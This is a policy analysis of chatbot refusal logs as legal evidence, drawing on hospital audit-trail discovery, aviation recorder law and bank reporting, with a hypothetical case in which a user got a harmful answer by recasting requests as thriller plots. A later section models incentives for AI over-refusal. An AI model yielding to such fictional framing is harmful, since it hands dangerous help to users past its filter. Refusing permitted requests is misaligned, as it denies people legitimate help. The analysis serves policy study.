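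A court may also order disclosure after a hospital says that an audit trail no longer exists. eDiscovery Today's *Information Obtained During the Depositions Leads to Re-Opening Discovery* (2026) describes *Harms v. Lewis*, in which hospital representatives essentially swore that the audit trails were gone. A judge accepted this and refused to order more disclosure. When lawyers later questioned the representatives in person, their answers contradicted parts of their sworn statements and suggested that some of the data might still exist. The representatives also did not know the retention policies well. In April 2026 an appeals court upheld a new order for the trails, the policies and better-informed witnesses. Adler might likewise do better by questioning an engineer than by accepting a written statement that the logs are gone.

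### Looking inside the live system

The newest disputes are about how much control a patient's expert should have over the search. Marva Burnette says that surgeons in Illinois operated on the wrong part of her spine. The hospital produced an audit trail in five spreadsheets covering about nine months. Her consultant swore that standard columns were missing, that someone seemed to have filtered the data, and that a trail ending in January 2022 could not show later changes. He proposed to watch and direct an employee extracting the data from the live system, which he thought would take at most three hours.

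The hospital's lawyers denied filtering anything but offered no sworn statement from a technician. They accepted a $50 contempt fine so they could appeal immediately. In *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025), the Illinois Appellate Court upheld the inspection order, though the trial judge still had to settle the details. The court relied on ordinary discovery rules, not on a patient's legal right to see her own records. This helps Adler, who has no such right to Cole's chat.

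That case also shows how easily people can misread a gap in a log. Burnette's side noted four breaks in the entries between one spreadsheet and the next. The hospital answered that three lasted only minutes, and that the fourth was a 19-hour period between two appointments when nobody had opened her chart. An hour without entries in a chatbot's log may also mean only that the user was not using it.

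A New Jersey appeals court approved an on-site inspection of a hospital's metadata in 2023, with several safeguards, according to the law firm Marshall Dennehey. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* explains that a Kentucky judge allowed an inspection and a full printout of the audit trail. But the judge would not make the hospital create a chart for an imaginary patient, reasoning that discovery is for learning facts that already exist.

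A developer could cite that ruling if Adler asked to repeat Cole's conversation on the same version of the model. Adler could reply that repeating the conversation is more like testing a machine, which the federal discovery rules expressly allow. Her argument seems better, because the Kentucky family mainly wanted to see how the software stored charts, whereas Adler claims that the software was defective.

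Sometimes the defendant does not have the audit trail. In *Peck v. Chung* (2026), a New York court issued a subpoena to the software company whose system held a medical practice's records. The court saw no basis for making the doctors pay for an inspection by the patients' expert. If Cole had used an app built on another company's model, Adler might have to seek the records from the model provider and pay her own expert.

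Audit trails also help defendants. *Caution* (2016), an article for medical professionals, notes that an audit trail can include evidence in the hospital's favour that the printed chart leaves out. A developer could similarly use its access records to show, for example, that a reviewer opened a flagged chat within minutes.

### Who refuses whom

Medicine has its own records of refusals. In most of them, the patient is the one refusing.

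Rena Truman died of cervical cancer in 1970, aged 30. Her doctor, Claude Thomas, said he had often advised her to have a Pap smear, which can detect the disease early, and that she had refused at least twice because of the cost. He admitted that he had not specifically explained the danger of going without the test, and his records did not mention that he had recommended it. A jury found for him, but the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Truman v. Thomas* (1980). It held that a doctor who recommends a test must also tell a patient who declines it about the important risks of declining.

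Lawyers call this informed refusal, and it gives doctors a reason to record both what they explained and how the patient answered. The closest parallel in Cole's chat is the crisis message at 21:20, which he ignored. By analogy with *Truman*, the number of referrals in a log matters less than what each one told the user. But Thomas had a duty to explain the risk because he was Truman's doctor, and no court is known to have imposed the same duty on a chatbot's developer.

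Emergency departments keep a record that looks more like Kamimura's format. In 1986 Congress passed a law to stop hospitals turning away emergency patients who couldn't pay. Under a federal regulation, 42 CFR 489.20(r), hospitals must keep a central log of everyone who seeks help at the emergency department, showing whether each person refused treatment, was refused treatment, or was transferred, admitted or discharged. The log therefore covers people whether or not the hospital treated them, much as the completeness invariant requires an outcome for every request.

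| Entry | Who refuses | What the entry tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Note in a chart that a patient declined a test | The patient | The doctor offered care and perhaps explained the risk |
| "Refused treatment" in the emergency log | The patient | The hospital offered care |
| "Was refused treatment" in the emergency log | The hospital | The hospital may have broken the law |
| Refusal record for a chatbot | The AI system | The developer tried to prevent harm and had some warning of it |

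A hospital that turned someone away is therefore tempted to hide the refusal by writing that the patient left or declined care, whereas a developer whose model gave a vague, partial answer might be tempted to call it a refusal. Regulators could use refusal records to choose which chats to read, just as inspectors can use a hospital's emergency log to choose which patients' files to read.

### Confidential safety work

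Hospitals worry that studying their own mistakes will produce evidence for plaintiffs. Congress responded in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act. Under the Act, a hospital can report errors to an approved patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. This material is called patient safety work product, and the Act creates a privilege that keeps it out of most lawsuits. The privilege does not cover the patient's chart, other original records, or information that exists separately from the safety system.

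The hardest disputes concern reports that state law already requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not claim the privilege for an incident report that state rules required. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court said that a hospital may keep such information in its safety system if it meets its state reporting duties in some other way. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the Act did not protect adverse incident reports required by Florida law. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), however, a federal appeals court ruled that a document can be privileged even if the hospital did not create it solely for the safety organisation.

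Hospitals have had less success protecting audit trails under older privileges. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS (2016) describes a hospital that claimed the privilege for peer review, in which doctors assess each other's work in confidence. The court rejected the claim because the hospital's system had generated the trail in the ordinary course of business and there was no evidence that the review committee had looked at it. A Pennsylvania ruling reproduced by Rieders Travis, a law firm, cites courts elsewhere that rejected both the peer review privilege and claims that the trails were work product.

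American law has no equivalent of the 2005 Act for AI developers. If Congress passed one, Adler could probably still get the log entry for the block at 21:16, because it is an original record. She might lose access to a later study of why the filter missed the thriller story. Whether that would be a good trade depends on whether developers would avoid such studies without the protection. Congress would also have to decide how to treat a log that a developer keeps for several purposes, such as tuning its filter and satisfying a regulator, since courts have disagreed on that question for hospital reports.

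### Does openness bring more claims?

A developer's lawyers may fear that telling people about failures will lead them to sue. The University of Michigan's health system tested a similar concern in 2001, when it began telling patients about medical errors, investigating what had happened, and offering compensation when it decided its care had been at fault. It continued to defend care it thought was reasonable. The programme was fully in place by early 2003.

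In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Allen Kachalia and colleagues used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare claims against the University of Michigan Health System before and after it adopted its disclosure program.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
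| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Lawsuits fell by about 65% and total liability costs by about 59%, but the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later years. The hospital system also employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could pay claimants without negotiating with outside insurers. Richard Boothman, who co-wrote the study, had led the programme. Because the hospital system introduced disclosure, investigation and early payment together, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from disclosure.

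A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) was better designed because it compared four Massachusetts hospitals running similar programmes with hospitals that had none. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that a hospital can admit errors without a large increase in lawsuits, but weaker evidence that admitting them reduces claims.

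A developer would find the programme hard to copy. Michigan's staff knew which patient they had harmed and could talk to that person, whereas the developer knows Cole's account but may not know that Adler exists until her lawyer writes. The studies also provide no evidence about publishing logs, because the hospitals disclosed errors privately to the people affected.

### Known patients and unknown users

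The strongest reason for the Florida and Alaska rules is that the defendant has nearly all the evidence, which is also true in chatbot cases. But in the Florida and Alaska cases, a clinician owed a duty to a known patient, and the law required the records. Adler would have to establish a duty of care to a stranger before the missing log could help her much. A legislature could address the second difference by requiring developers to keep refusal records for a fixed period, so that a gap would be a breach and not just the result of a deletion schedule.

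Scale also affects what a missing entry implies. If a chatbot handles 100 million requests a day and its log randomly loses one entry in a million, 100 entries disappear every day, so an auditor would learn little from finding a few missing. But the chance of losing any particular entry, such as Cole's at 21:31, is only one in a million. A developer that had claimed that level of reliability would struggle to explain how the entry that mattered was lost by accident.

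Accidental losses tend to come in clusters, however, because a failing server loses many entries at once. Adler's lawyers should ask whether other users' entries from the same minute also disappeared. If thousands did, an accident is a plausible explanation. If only Cole's entry did, that would be some evidence that someone had removed it.

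## What does the law on aircraft recorders show?

American aviation law requires airliners to carry recorders and restricts how lawyers and journalists can use some of the recordings. Neither rule has an equivalent for chatbot logs.

An airliner has two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, heading and the positions of the controls. Federal rules require at least 88 of these measurements for airliners built since August 2002. The cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background noise, from which investigators can work out details such as engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, requires both recorders and sets how many hours each must hold before overwriting the oldest data.

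After a crash, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes them. The NTSB, an independent federal agency, looks for causes and recommends changes but does not decide who should pay. Its laboratory extracts the audio, and its staff write a transcript with help from a group that normally includes people from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The airline therefore can't study the recording alone before anyone else hears it. In Adler's case, by contrast, the first person to read Cole's chat was an employee of the developer.

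### Who gets to hear the cockpit

Under section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Board may not publish a cockpit recording. But it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports.

A party to a lawsuit needs a judge's permission to get the audio. Under Section 1154(a) of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the judge can allow discovery only after reviewing the recording in private and deciding that the available transcript doesn't give the party enough information for a fair trial, and that the recording is necessary for one. The judge must then restrict the recording to that case and to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. A judge can release unpublished parts of the transcript on similar terms, but only if the recording is unavailable.

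Judges sometimes grant permission. Holland & Knight (2010), a law firm, describes a case against Continental Airlines and others in which the court ordered disclosure of the audio under a protective order. The Board had finished its investigation, so the court saw little danger that disclosure would disrupt it. The court also noted that a cockpit recording is "often the only piece of neutral evidence in an air crash case".

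These limits cover only voice and video, so litigants can get flight data through discovery, like most other company records. If Congress copied the scheme for chatbots, Adler could get the filter entry from 21:16 the same way, because its time and category would resemble flight data. The text of the chat would resemble cockpit audio, so she would have to persuade a judge that she needed it. That shouldn't be hard if nothing else shows what the system wrote to Cole at 21:31.

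A protective order could still hurt the next person with a similar injury, because it would stop Adler's lawyers from sharing the chat. Rapoport (2023), a lawyer for crash victims, writes in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* that air crash litigation has "long been shrouded in secrecy".

### Facts without the official verdict

Section 1154(b) bars the use of any part of the Board's accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) distinguishes that report from the investigators' factual reports, which no statute keeps out of court. Investigators can testify about facts they found but not about the cause of the accident, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires them to get advance approval from the Board's top lawyer.

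The difference matters in a lawsuit over an accident like Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of the side of the Boeing 737 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) attributes the accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. A passenger suing Boeing could not show the jury that conclusion, but could use the factual evidence that four bolts were missing.

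A similar rule for chatbots would let Adler use an investigator's timeline of Cole's chat but not an official finding that the filter was badly designed. She would have to pay an expert to reach that conclusion again, but the expert could start from facts that a neutral body had collected, which she does not have now.

### The international test and two British cases

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under these standards, a country may use cockpit recordings, statements to investigators and certain other records only for accident investigation. The exception is when a designated authority decides that the case for disclosing or using a record outweighs the likely harm to that investigation or future ones. If someone wants the record for a lawsuit, the authority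 must first find that an important fact can't be established without it.

This test puts more weight on future investigations than the American one, under which the judge considers whether a party can get a fair trial. In Britain, the High Court applies the balancing test. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham airshow in Sussex, killing 11 people, and the police asked for material held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The court let them have cockpit film but not what the pilot had told investigators, because it feared that people would be less willing to talk to investigators if the police could obtain their statements.

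Cole's chat is more like the film, because it existed before anyone began investigating. If the employee who closed his account later explained the decision to a safety investigator, that explanation would be more like the pilot's statement.

British courts are also more willing to admit official reports. In *Hoyle v Rogers* (2014), the Court of Appeal let the family of a man killed in a biplane crash use the Branch's report, including the investigators' opinions, in their claim against the pilot. Section 1154(b) would have kept a similar report by the American Board out of court.

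### Flights on which nothing goes wrong

Most refusals aren't followed by an injury, so a refusal log is more like the data airlines collect from ordinary flights than like a crash recording. In a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline analyses this data for early signs of trouble, such as planes descending too fast towards a particular airport. A developer could analyse its refusal log in the same way, for example to measure how often users get an answer within half an hour of a refusal.

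Airlines and pilots' associations liked these programmes but said they would stop taking part unless a regulation prevented the FAA from using the data to punish them. The FAA first proposed to give up only punitive uses and keep the right to use the data in remedial enforcement. Most commenters objected, and the agency dropped the distinction. Under the final rule, 14 CFR 13.401, published in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

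To get this protection, an airline must submit a plan for collecting the data and correcting the problems it reveals. The airline must also report each correction to the FAA and send summary statistics, though not data from individual flights. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline leaves a known danger uncorrected or continues a pattern of violations after a warning. It can also use the statistics to decide where to send inspectors, and can punish violations that the inspectors find independently.

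A developer might accept a similar bargain, in which it would give a regulator regular figures on refusals and failures and the regulator would agree not to fine it over them. The exception for deliberate acts could be hard to apply, since the aviation rule doesn't define them. If a developer knew that fictional stories were defeating its filter and still hadn't fixed it after a year, it might have acted deliberately, or it might have been working on a repair that kept failing.

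This bargain would cost Adler little, because the rule binds only the FAA and does not mention private lawsuits.

### Reports that pilots volunteer

Pilots also report mistakes and hazards through Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). A pilot who reports a minor, inadvertent violation may receive a letter of correction instead of a penalty. The FAA's *Order 8000.82* (2003) notes that participation is voluntary for both airlines and employees. Airlines have argued that pilots would stop reporting if crash victims' lawyers could read what they wrote.

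One federal judge accepted this argument in a case about American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The airline refused to give the plaintiffs 23 documents from its reporting programme. Judge Marcus (1997), in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, recognised a qualified privilege for them. The plaintiffs could overcome it by showing a substantial need for particular documents and undue hardship without them. He reasoned that many reports would never be written without a privilege, so denying it would give plaintiffs little extra evidence.

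The plaintiffs warned that an airline could report every known hazard through the confidential programme, and nobody could then prove that the airline had notice. Marcus called the concern legitimate but expected serious errors to leave records elsewhere, for example with air traffic controllers. That assumption is weaker for a chatbot. No outside party was monitoring Cole's conversation, and a safety problem might appear only in the developer's own files.

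Another judge rejected the privilege after a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. A magistrate judge had ruled that Comair must produce its pilots' reports, and Judge Forester reviewed that ruling in *Opinion and Order*. Comair argued that the reporting programme would "wither and die" without confidentiality. Forester upheld the ruling and said the airline should take that argument to Congress or the FAA, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008).

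Federal law already limited public release of the reports, but Forester did not think that giving them to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order counted as public release. He also noted that the Cali decision came before an FAA regulation that expressly allowed disclosure by court order.

Later courts have sided with Forester. *Hill v. JetBlue Airways Corporation* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, cites decisions from Pennsylvania and New York that also ordered airlines to produce their reports, and notes that Cali was the only federal decision to recognise the privilege. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety group, has asked lawmakers for a qualified exception from discovery like the one for cockpit recordings. In 2012 Congress restricted what the FAA may release to the public, but it did not exempt the reports from discovery.

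The predicted collapse in reporting doesn't seem to have happened. Claims Journal (2008) reports that Southwest Airlines supported its rival Comair, warning that employees would be much less likely to report problems. Comair said it would stay in the programme despite the ruling, and 13 years later JetBlue still had reports to dispute. This is modest evidence that reporting can continue even when reports are open to discovery. It doesn't show how many pilots kept quiet, and those who reported could still hope for leniency from the FAA.

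Fear of lawsuits might also stop a developer's employee from warning in a memo that people keep getting past the filter by presenting their requests as thriller plots. But as with hospital safety reports, a privilege for that memo could deprive Adler of her best proof that the developer had notice of the problem.

### Two hours of sound

The voice recorder on Flight 1282 kept only the most recent two hours of sound. The door plug came off at about 17:12, and the plane landed safely. The airline's manual told pilots to cut power to the recorder after an accident if possible, but nobody did, so it kept recording in the parked plane. When maintenance staff cut the power, the oldest remaining sound dated from 18:31. The Los Angeles Times (2024) quoted Jennifer Homendy, the Board's chair, as saying that the recording was "completely overwritten".

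The flight data recorder had kept about 68 hours of measurements, including the whole accident flight, so investigators could study how the plane had flown. But they could not fully explain why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to talk over the interphone. The NTSB lists more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten cockpit audio.

American law is moving to cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* says the rule already covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, and that most older ones must have the longer recorders by 16 May 2030. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) puts the extra cost for a new aircraft at no more than about $5,200. The equipment needed to replace the recorders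 in the existing fleet would cost roughly $582 million.

Besides the objections to cost, thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns, and some pilots feared that employers would misread a day's worth of conversation. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings for civil penalties or action against a pilot's licence, but acknowledged that it cannot control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back. A chatbot's users could raise a similar objection to longer storage, and they have less influence over the developer than a pilots' union has over an airline.

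How long a record needs to last depends on how quickly someone realises it matters. In 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a crowded taxiway in San Francisco, and the recorder overwrote the audio before the airline understood how serious the incident was. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the shooter's account, so a 30-day limit would have erased the flagged conversations before anyone could sue.

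The Alaska case also involved a record that was never made, a problem that keeping records longer would not have solved. Boeing's workers opened the door plug at the factory, and someone later closed it without the four bolts. The company's procedure required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection, but nobody made one. The Board never established who opened the plug. It concluded that the bolts had been missing partly from the undamaged edges of the bolt holes. If a developer never logged the answer at 21:31, Adler would have no comparable evidence, except perhaps the chat on Cole's phone.

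### Protection without an investigator

The restrictions on cockpit recordings are part of a system that AI developers mostly lack.

| | American airliner | Consumer chatbot in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What must the record contain? | Federal rules set the contents and the minimum hours | The developer mostly decides |
| How secure is it? | A sealed unit built to survive a crash | Usually a database that the developer controls |
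| Who examines it first after an injury? | Usually the Safety Board | Usually the developer |
| What does the public learn? | Relevant parts of the transcript, and factual reports | What the developer chooses to say, or what emerges in court |

A developer could voluntarily match some of this by adopting a fixed format such as Kamimura's and registering its entries with an outside log. Refusal records and flight recorders are also closer in security than they seem, because recorder hardware protects evidence from fire and impact better than from the airline. The recorder on Flight 1282 was undamaged, but it overwrote the audio because its power stayed on.

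The lack of an investigator is harder to remedy. No American agency routinely takes a chatbot's logs after an injury, establishes the facts and publishes them. State attorneys general can demand records, but they do so to enforce the law and have no duty to explain what happened to Adler.

If Congress applied section 1154(a) to chat logs without creating such an agency, Adler would have no published transcript. An air crash plaintiff starts with one and asks the judge for whatever is missing, but Adler would have to explain why she needed a conversation she had never seen. A sensible judge would probably still let her have it. But if Congress also gave the developer a privilege for internal safety reports, she might get the chat and still be unable to show that the developer had known about the thriller trick for months.

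Many air passengers can also recover money without proving what went wrong. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for proven losses from a passenger's death or bodily injury in an accident on board. Up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $200,000, the airline is liable even if it took care. Above that amount, it can avoid liability only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

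Adler has no such guarantee. If a privilege denied her the evidence she needed to prove negligence or a defect, she could have to pay for her own treatment. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting refusal records only if people injured with the help of a chatbot's answers were guaranteed a similar payment.

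## Do refusal records push developers to refuse too much?

Airlines warned that pilots would stop reporting mistakes if lawyers could read the reports. An AI developer that expects its records to reach a jury might refuse requests it ought to answer. The answer at 21:31 could cost the developer millions, whereas a novelist needlessly refused the same answer would probably complain and try another chatbot. But Adler's lawyers can also use refusals as evidence that the developer knew of the danger, so keeping records might make a developer more willing to answer.

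### One request, two calculations

A simple model illustrates how both effects could work for a borderline request, such as a question about how a poison affects the body. The model is original to this report, and its figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an answer leads to an injury | 1 in 100,000 |
| H | Loss from the injury | $5 million |
| B | Benefit of the answer to everyone, including the user | $80 |
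| q | Chance that the developer has to pay for the injury | 0.2 |
| s | Share of the benefit that the developer receives | 0.05 |
| v | Value of a recorded refusal to the developer as a defence | $0 at first |
| n | Cost of a recorded refusal to the developer as proof of notice | $0 at first |

Society gains from a refusal when the expected harm is greater than the benefit:

> pH > B

The developer refuses when its own expected gain from refusing is greater than its share of the benefit:

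> qpH + v − n > sB

The expected harm is $5 million ÷ 100,000, or $50. The benefit is $80, so society is $30 better off if the chatbot answers. But the developer expects to pay 0.2 × $50, or $10, in liability and to receive 0.05 × $80, or $4, of the benefit, so it has the chatbot refuse.

The records don't affect this decision yet, because v and n are both zero. The developer refuses too much because it bears a fifth of the harm but receives a twentieth of the benefit. If the two shares were equal, it would make the same choice as society.

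If a recorded refusal also has some value as a defence, the developer has even more reason to refuse. Suppose instead that it has no such value and costs the developer $7 on average as proof of notice. The gain from refusing then falls from $10 to $3, which is less than $4, so the developer answers. In this example, recording refusals leads the developer to answer whenever a record's average cost as proof of notice (n) exceeds its value as a defence (v) by more than $6.

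The notice cost happened to produce the right decision in that example, but it can also produce a dangerous one. Suppose the chance of injury is 1 in 10,000, which raises the expected harm to $500, and victims so rarely trace an injury to a chatbot that q is only 0.01. The developer's expected liability from answering is then $5, so without records it refuses, as it should, but with a notice cost of $7 it answers.

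Records can also raise q, because a complete log includes the harmful answers and makes them easier to prove. If q rose from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first example, the expected liability would be $15. The developer would then refuse even with a notice cost of $7, because $15 minus $7 is $8, which is still more than $4.

Records can therefore push a developer either way, and nobody has measured v or n. The notice cost also depends on what the developer does next. The two refusals Cole received hurt the developer mainly because it answered him afterwards. A developer worried about notice could refuse less readily at the start, or keep refusing a user once it had begun.

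### What doctors do when patients can sue

Doctors have faced a similar choice for decades. Defensive medicine means ordering tests or avoiding patients mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. In 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many claims, including obstetrics and neurosurgery. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005), nine in ten said they practised defensive medicine. More than half of the emergency doctors, orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons said their most recent defensive act was ordering a scan or X-ray they did not think the patient needed. Specialists often said they used technology to create a trail of evidence for their judgement, and a refusal log could do the same for a developer.

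Another finding more closely resembles over-refusal. Of the doctors surveyed, 42% said they had restricted their practices since 2000 because of liability concerns. Some had stopped performing procedures prone to complications, and some avoided patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue.

The survey probably overstates the problem for the country as a whole. *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* explains that the researchers chose Pennsylvania because malpractice claims and rising premiums had hit it particularly hard. Several insurers had recently left the state. Doctors there had an obvious reason to blame lawsuits for their decisions. The nine-in-ten figure also counts doctors, not tests, so it can't show how much treatment would change if nobody could sue.

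The American military's health system is a better comparison. Active-duty patients cannot sue over care from military doctors on a base. Their families can sue, and so can retirees and any patient the system sends to a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how care changes when patients cannot sue.

Invented prices can show roughly how their method works. Suppose a hospital stay for an active-duty patient costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base. Military and civilian hospitals differ in ways unrelated to lawsuits, which may explain some of the $1,000 difference. So the researchers look at family members, who can sue in both places. If their stays cost $9,500 on base and $10,000 off base, the researchers attribute $500 of the difference to those unrelated factors. The other $500, or 5% of the civilian price, is the estimated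 effect of immunity.

The actual estimate was also about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the study covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber got a similar spending estimate from base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals they could sue. They found no sign that patients without the right to sue did worse.

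This study deserves much more weight than the survey in estimating the size of the effect, because it measured what doctors did and included patients who had no right to sue. The survey is better evidence of motives, since no one can tell from spending data whether a doctor ordered a scan to create a paper trail. Both results could be true, because nearly every doctor could act defensively now and then while total spending rose by only a few per cent. However, Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". The patients they studied were healthier than most Americans, and the doctors were more likely to be on salary.

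Frakes, in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, finds that immunity from lawsuits in the military system seems to have increased caesareans and made treatment during childbirth more intensive. People often treat a high rate of caesareans as a sign of defensive medicine, which would lead us to expect the opposite. In that setting, the threat of a lawsuit may have restrained doctors from intervening. The model allows for the same possibility with chatbots.

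Defensive habits might protect the people who adopt them. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* describes a study in which higher-spending doctors faced fewer malpractice claims in six of seven specialties. Among internal medicine doctors, the lowest-spending fifth had a 1.5% chance of facing an allegation the following year, compared with 0.3% for the highest-spending fifth. If extra tests caused that difference, a medical version of v would be well above zero. But the study was observational, and the doctors may also have differed in skill or manner. The highest-spending fifth also spent about $20,000 more per hospital stay, and other people paid most of that.

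Lawsuits can change behaviour before anyone loses one. In *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, Fang, Li and Xiang (2025) matched insurance claims to malpractice suits in a Chinese city. After a suit, doctors turned away more high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, without better results for patients. Doctors in departments the suit hadn't named also reacted. The response was similar whether the hospital won or lost, and it disappeared within ten weeks. Fang and colleagues attribute it mainly to fear rather than financial loss.

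A developer's reaction could last longer than a doctor's, because a doctor's fear fades but a filter that an engineer has made stricter stays strict until someone changes it. The filter also affects every user at once. On the other hand, a large company can calculate the expected cost of a lawsuit more calmly than a surgeon can. Jena notes that research has generally found only a modest effect of malpractice exposure on doctors and hospitals, so the medical evidence gives little reason to expect a large rise in refusals.

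### Warnings that doctors ignore

Prescribing software is a closer comparison because a company designs it, it acts automatically, and it records how people respond to its warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the prescription or override the alert.

The makers of drug-interaction software have a reason to include every interaction they can find. Ridgely and Greenberg report in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that the makers' lawyers were advising them that a missing interaction could become the focus of a lawsuit. The makers therefore produced far too many alerts, and some used contracts to stop hospitals from changing how severe each alert appeared. Needless alerts take up doctors' time, not the makers', so the makers have little financial reason to remove them.

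Doctors responded by ignoring most of the alerts. In studies that Ridgely and Greenberg cite, clinicians went ahead with 88% or 89% of the prescriptions that had triggered an alert. In another, they rated only one alert in nine as helpful. The American Medical Association cites a later study in which doctors at a large teaching hospital system overrode 95.1% of alerts about drug interactions. Some of those overrides were surely correct, but a doctor who dismisses 19 out of 20 alerts can easily dismiss an important one.

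The software also logs each override, so a patient's lawyer can show that the doctor saw a warning and carried on. Ridgely and Greenberg describe a "Catch-22" in which the maker protects itself by adding so many alerts that the doctor cannot consider them all, and the log then makes the doctor look careless.

In 2012, there was practically no case law on whether makers of clinical decision support systems could be held liable for leaving out warnings. *Clinical decision support systems could be modified* (2011) concluded that makers could offer fewer, better-chosen warnings without a high risk of litigation. If so, they were overreacting to a threat that courts had barely tested. AI developers are in much the same position.

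The override figures also matter for how strong Cole's refusals are as evidence. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 people in a month, of whom 10 are dangerous. A refused user then has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the developer widens the filter so that it stops 10,000 people, of whom 12 are dangerous, the chance falls to 0.12%. The wider filter catches two more dangerous people, but each refusal is a much weaker warning. The developer could truthfully tell Adler's jury that almost everyone it refuses is harmless. Over-refusal would thus make each refusal weaker evidence that the developer had notice of a danger, which would give the developer another reason to refuse too much.

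The comparison is limited because a doctor can override an alert with a click, but a chatbot's user can't override a refusal. The user has to rephrase the request, as Cole did, or go elsewhere. If harmless users make a habit of rephrasing, people like Cole will be harder to spot.

### Banks that report too much

Banks must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank that misses one can face a large fine, but it pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006) modeled the consequences of these incentives mathematically in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

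In simplified form, a bank reports a transaction when the expected fine for staying silent is greater than the cost of a report:

> β × I × F > c

Here β is the chance that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government would discover the laundering without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of reporting. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's screening is right 90% of the time. Then a suspicious-looking transaction has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and a clean-looking one about 0.11%. If I is 10% and a report costs $30, the bank will report even clean-looking transactions once the fine exceeds about $268,000.

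At that point the bank reports everything. The chance that a reported transaction is laundering falls from 8.3% to 1%, the rate among all transactions, which investigators already knew. Takáts concludes that raising fines first increases successful prosecutions and then reduces them. Fines can also be too low, because a bank that risks nothing won't monitor its customers.

Takáts compares bank reports with product warnings. An injured customer may sue a company that leaves out a warning, but a useless warning harms no one who is easy to identify. Needless refusals resemble useless warnings in this respect, although a refused user knows that the chatbot didn't help.

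American data from the time fitted the theory. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But investigators may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, so the figures don't prove that excessive reporting caused the decline.

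Better evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that regulators inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that were not inspected. An inspection led a bank to file about 18% more reports. The authority that received the reports found that high-risk and low-risk ones had increased by similar proportions, whereas most of the extra reports should have been worthless if the banks had merely been protecting themselves. The effect came from inspections that ended in some action against the bank, which could be as mild as a letter.

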